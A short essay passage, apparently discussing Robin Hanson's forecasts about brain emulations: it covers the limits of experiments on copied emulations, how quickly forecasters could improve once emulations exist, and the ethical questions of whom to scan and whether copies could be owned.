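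Such experiments would have limits. Researchers who tested ten thousand copies of Ben would learn very precisely how Ben behaves but very little about Carol, so they could repeat psychology's old mistake of studying a narrow group and generalising to everyone. They also couldn't learn from one town what would happen if the whole world adopted the same rule, since the rest of the economy would react. And emulations who suspected they were in an experiment might behave unusually well.

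None of this can improve a forecast made before emulations exist. Once they do, forecasters could catch up quickly. In the forecasting tournament, researchers predicted the same later months twice, and their errors were about a fifth smaller after they had seen the first six months of the pandemic than they had been in May. Emulations running at a thousand times human speed would get through their first six months in under five hours. But by then people would already have had to use forecasts like Hanson's to decide whom to scan first and whether an owner could hold the copies as slaves.
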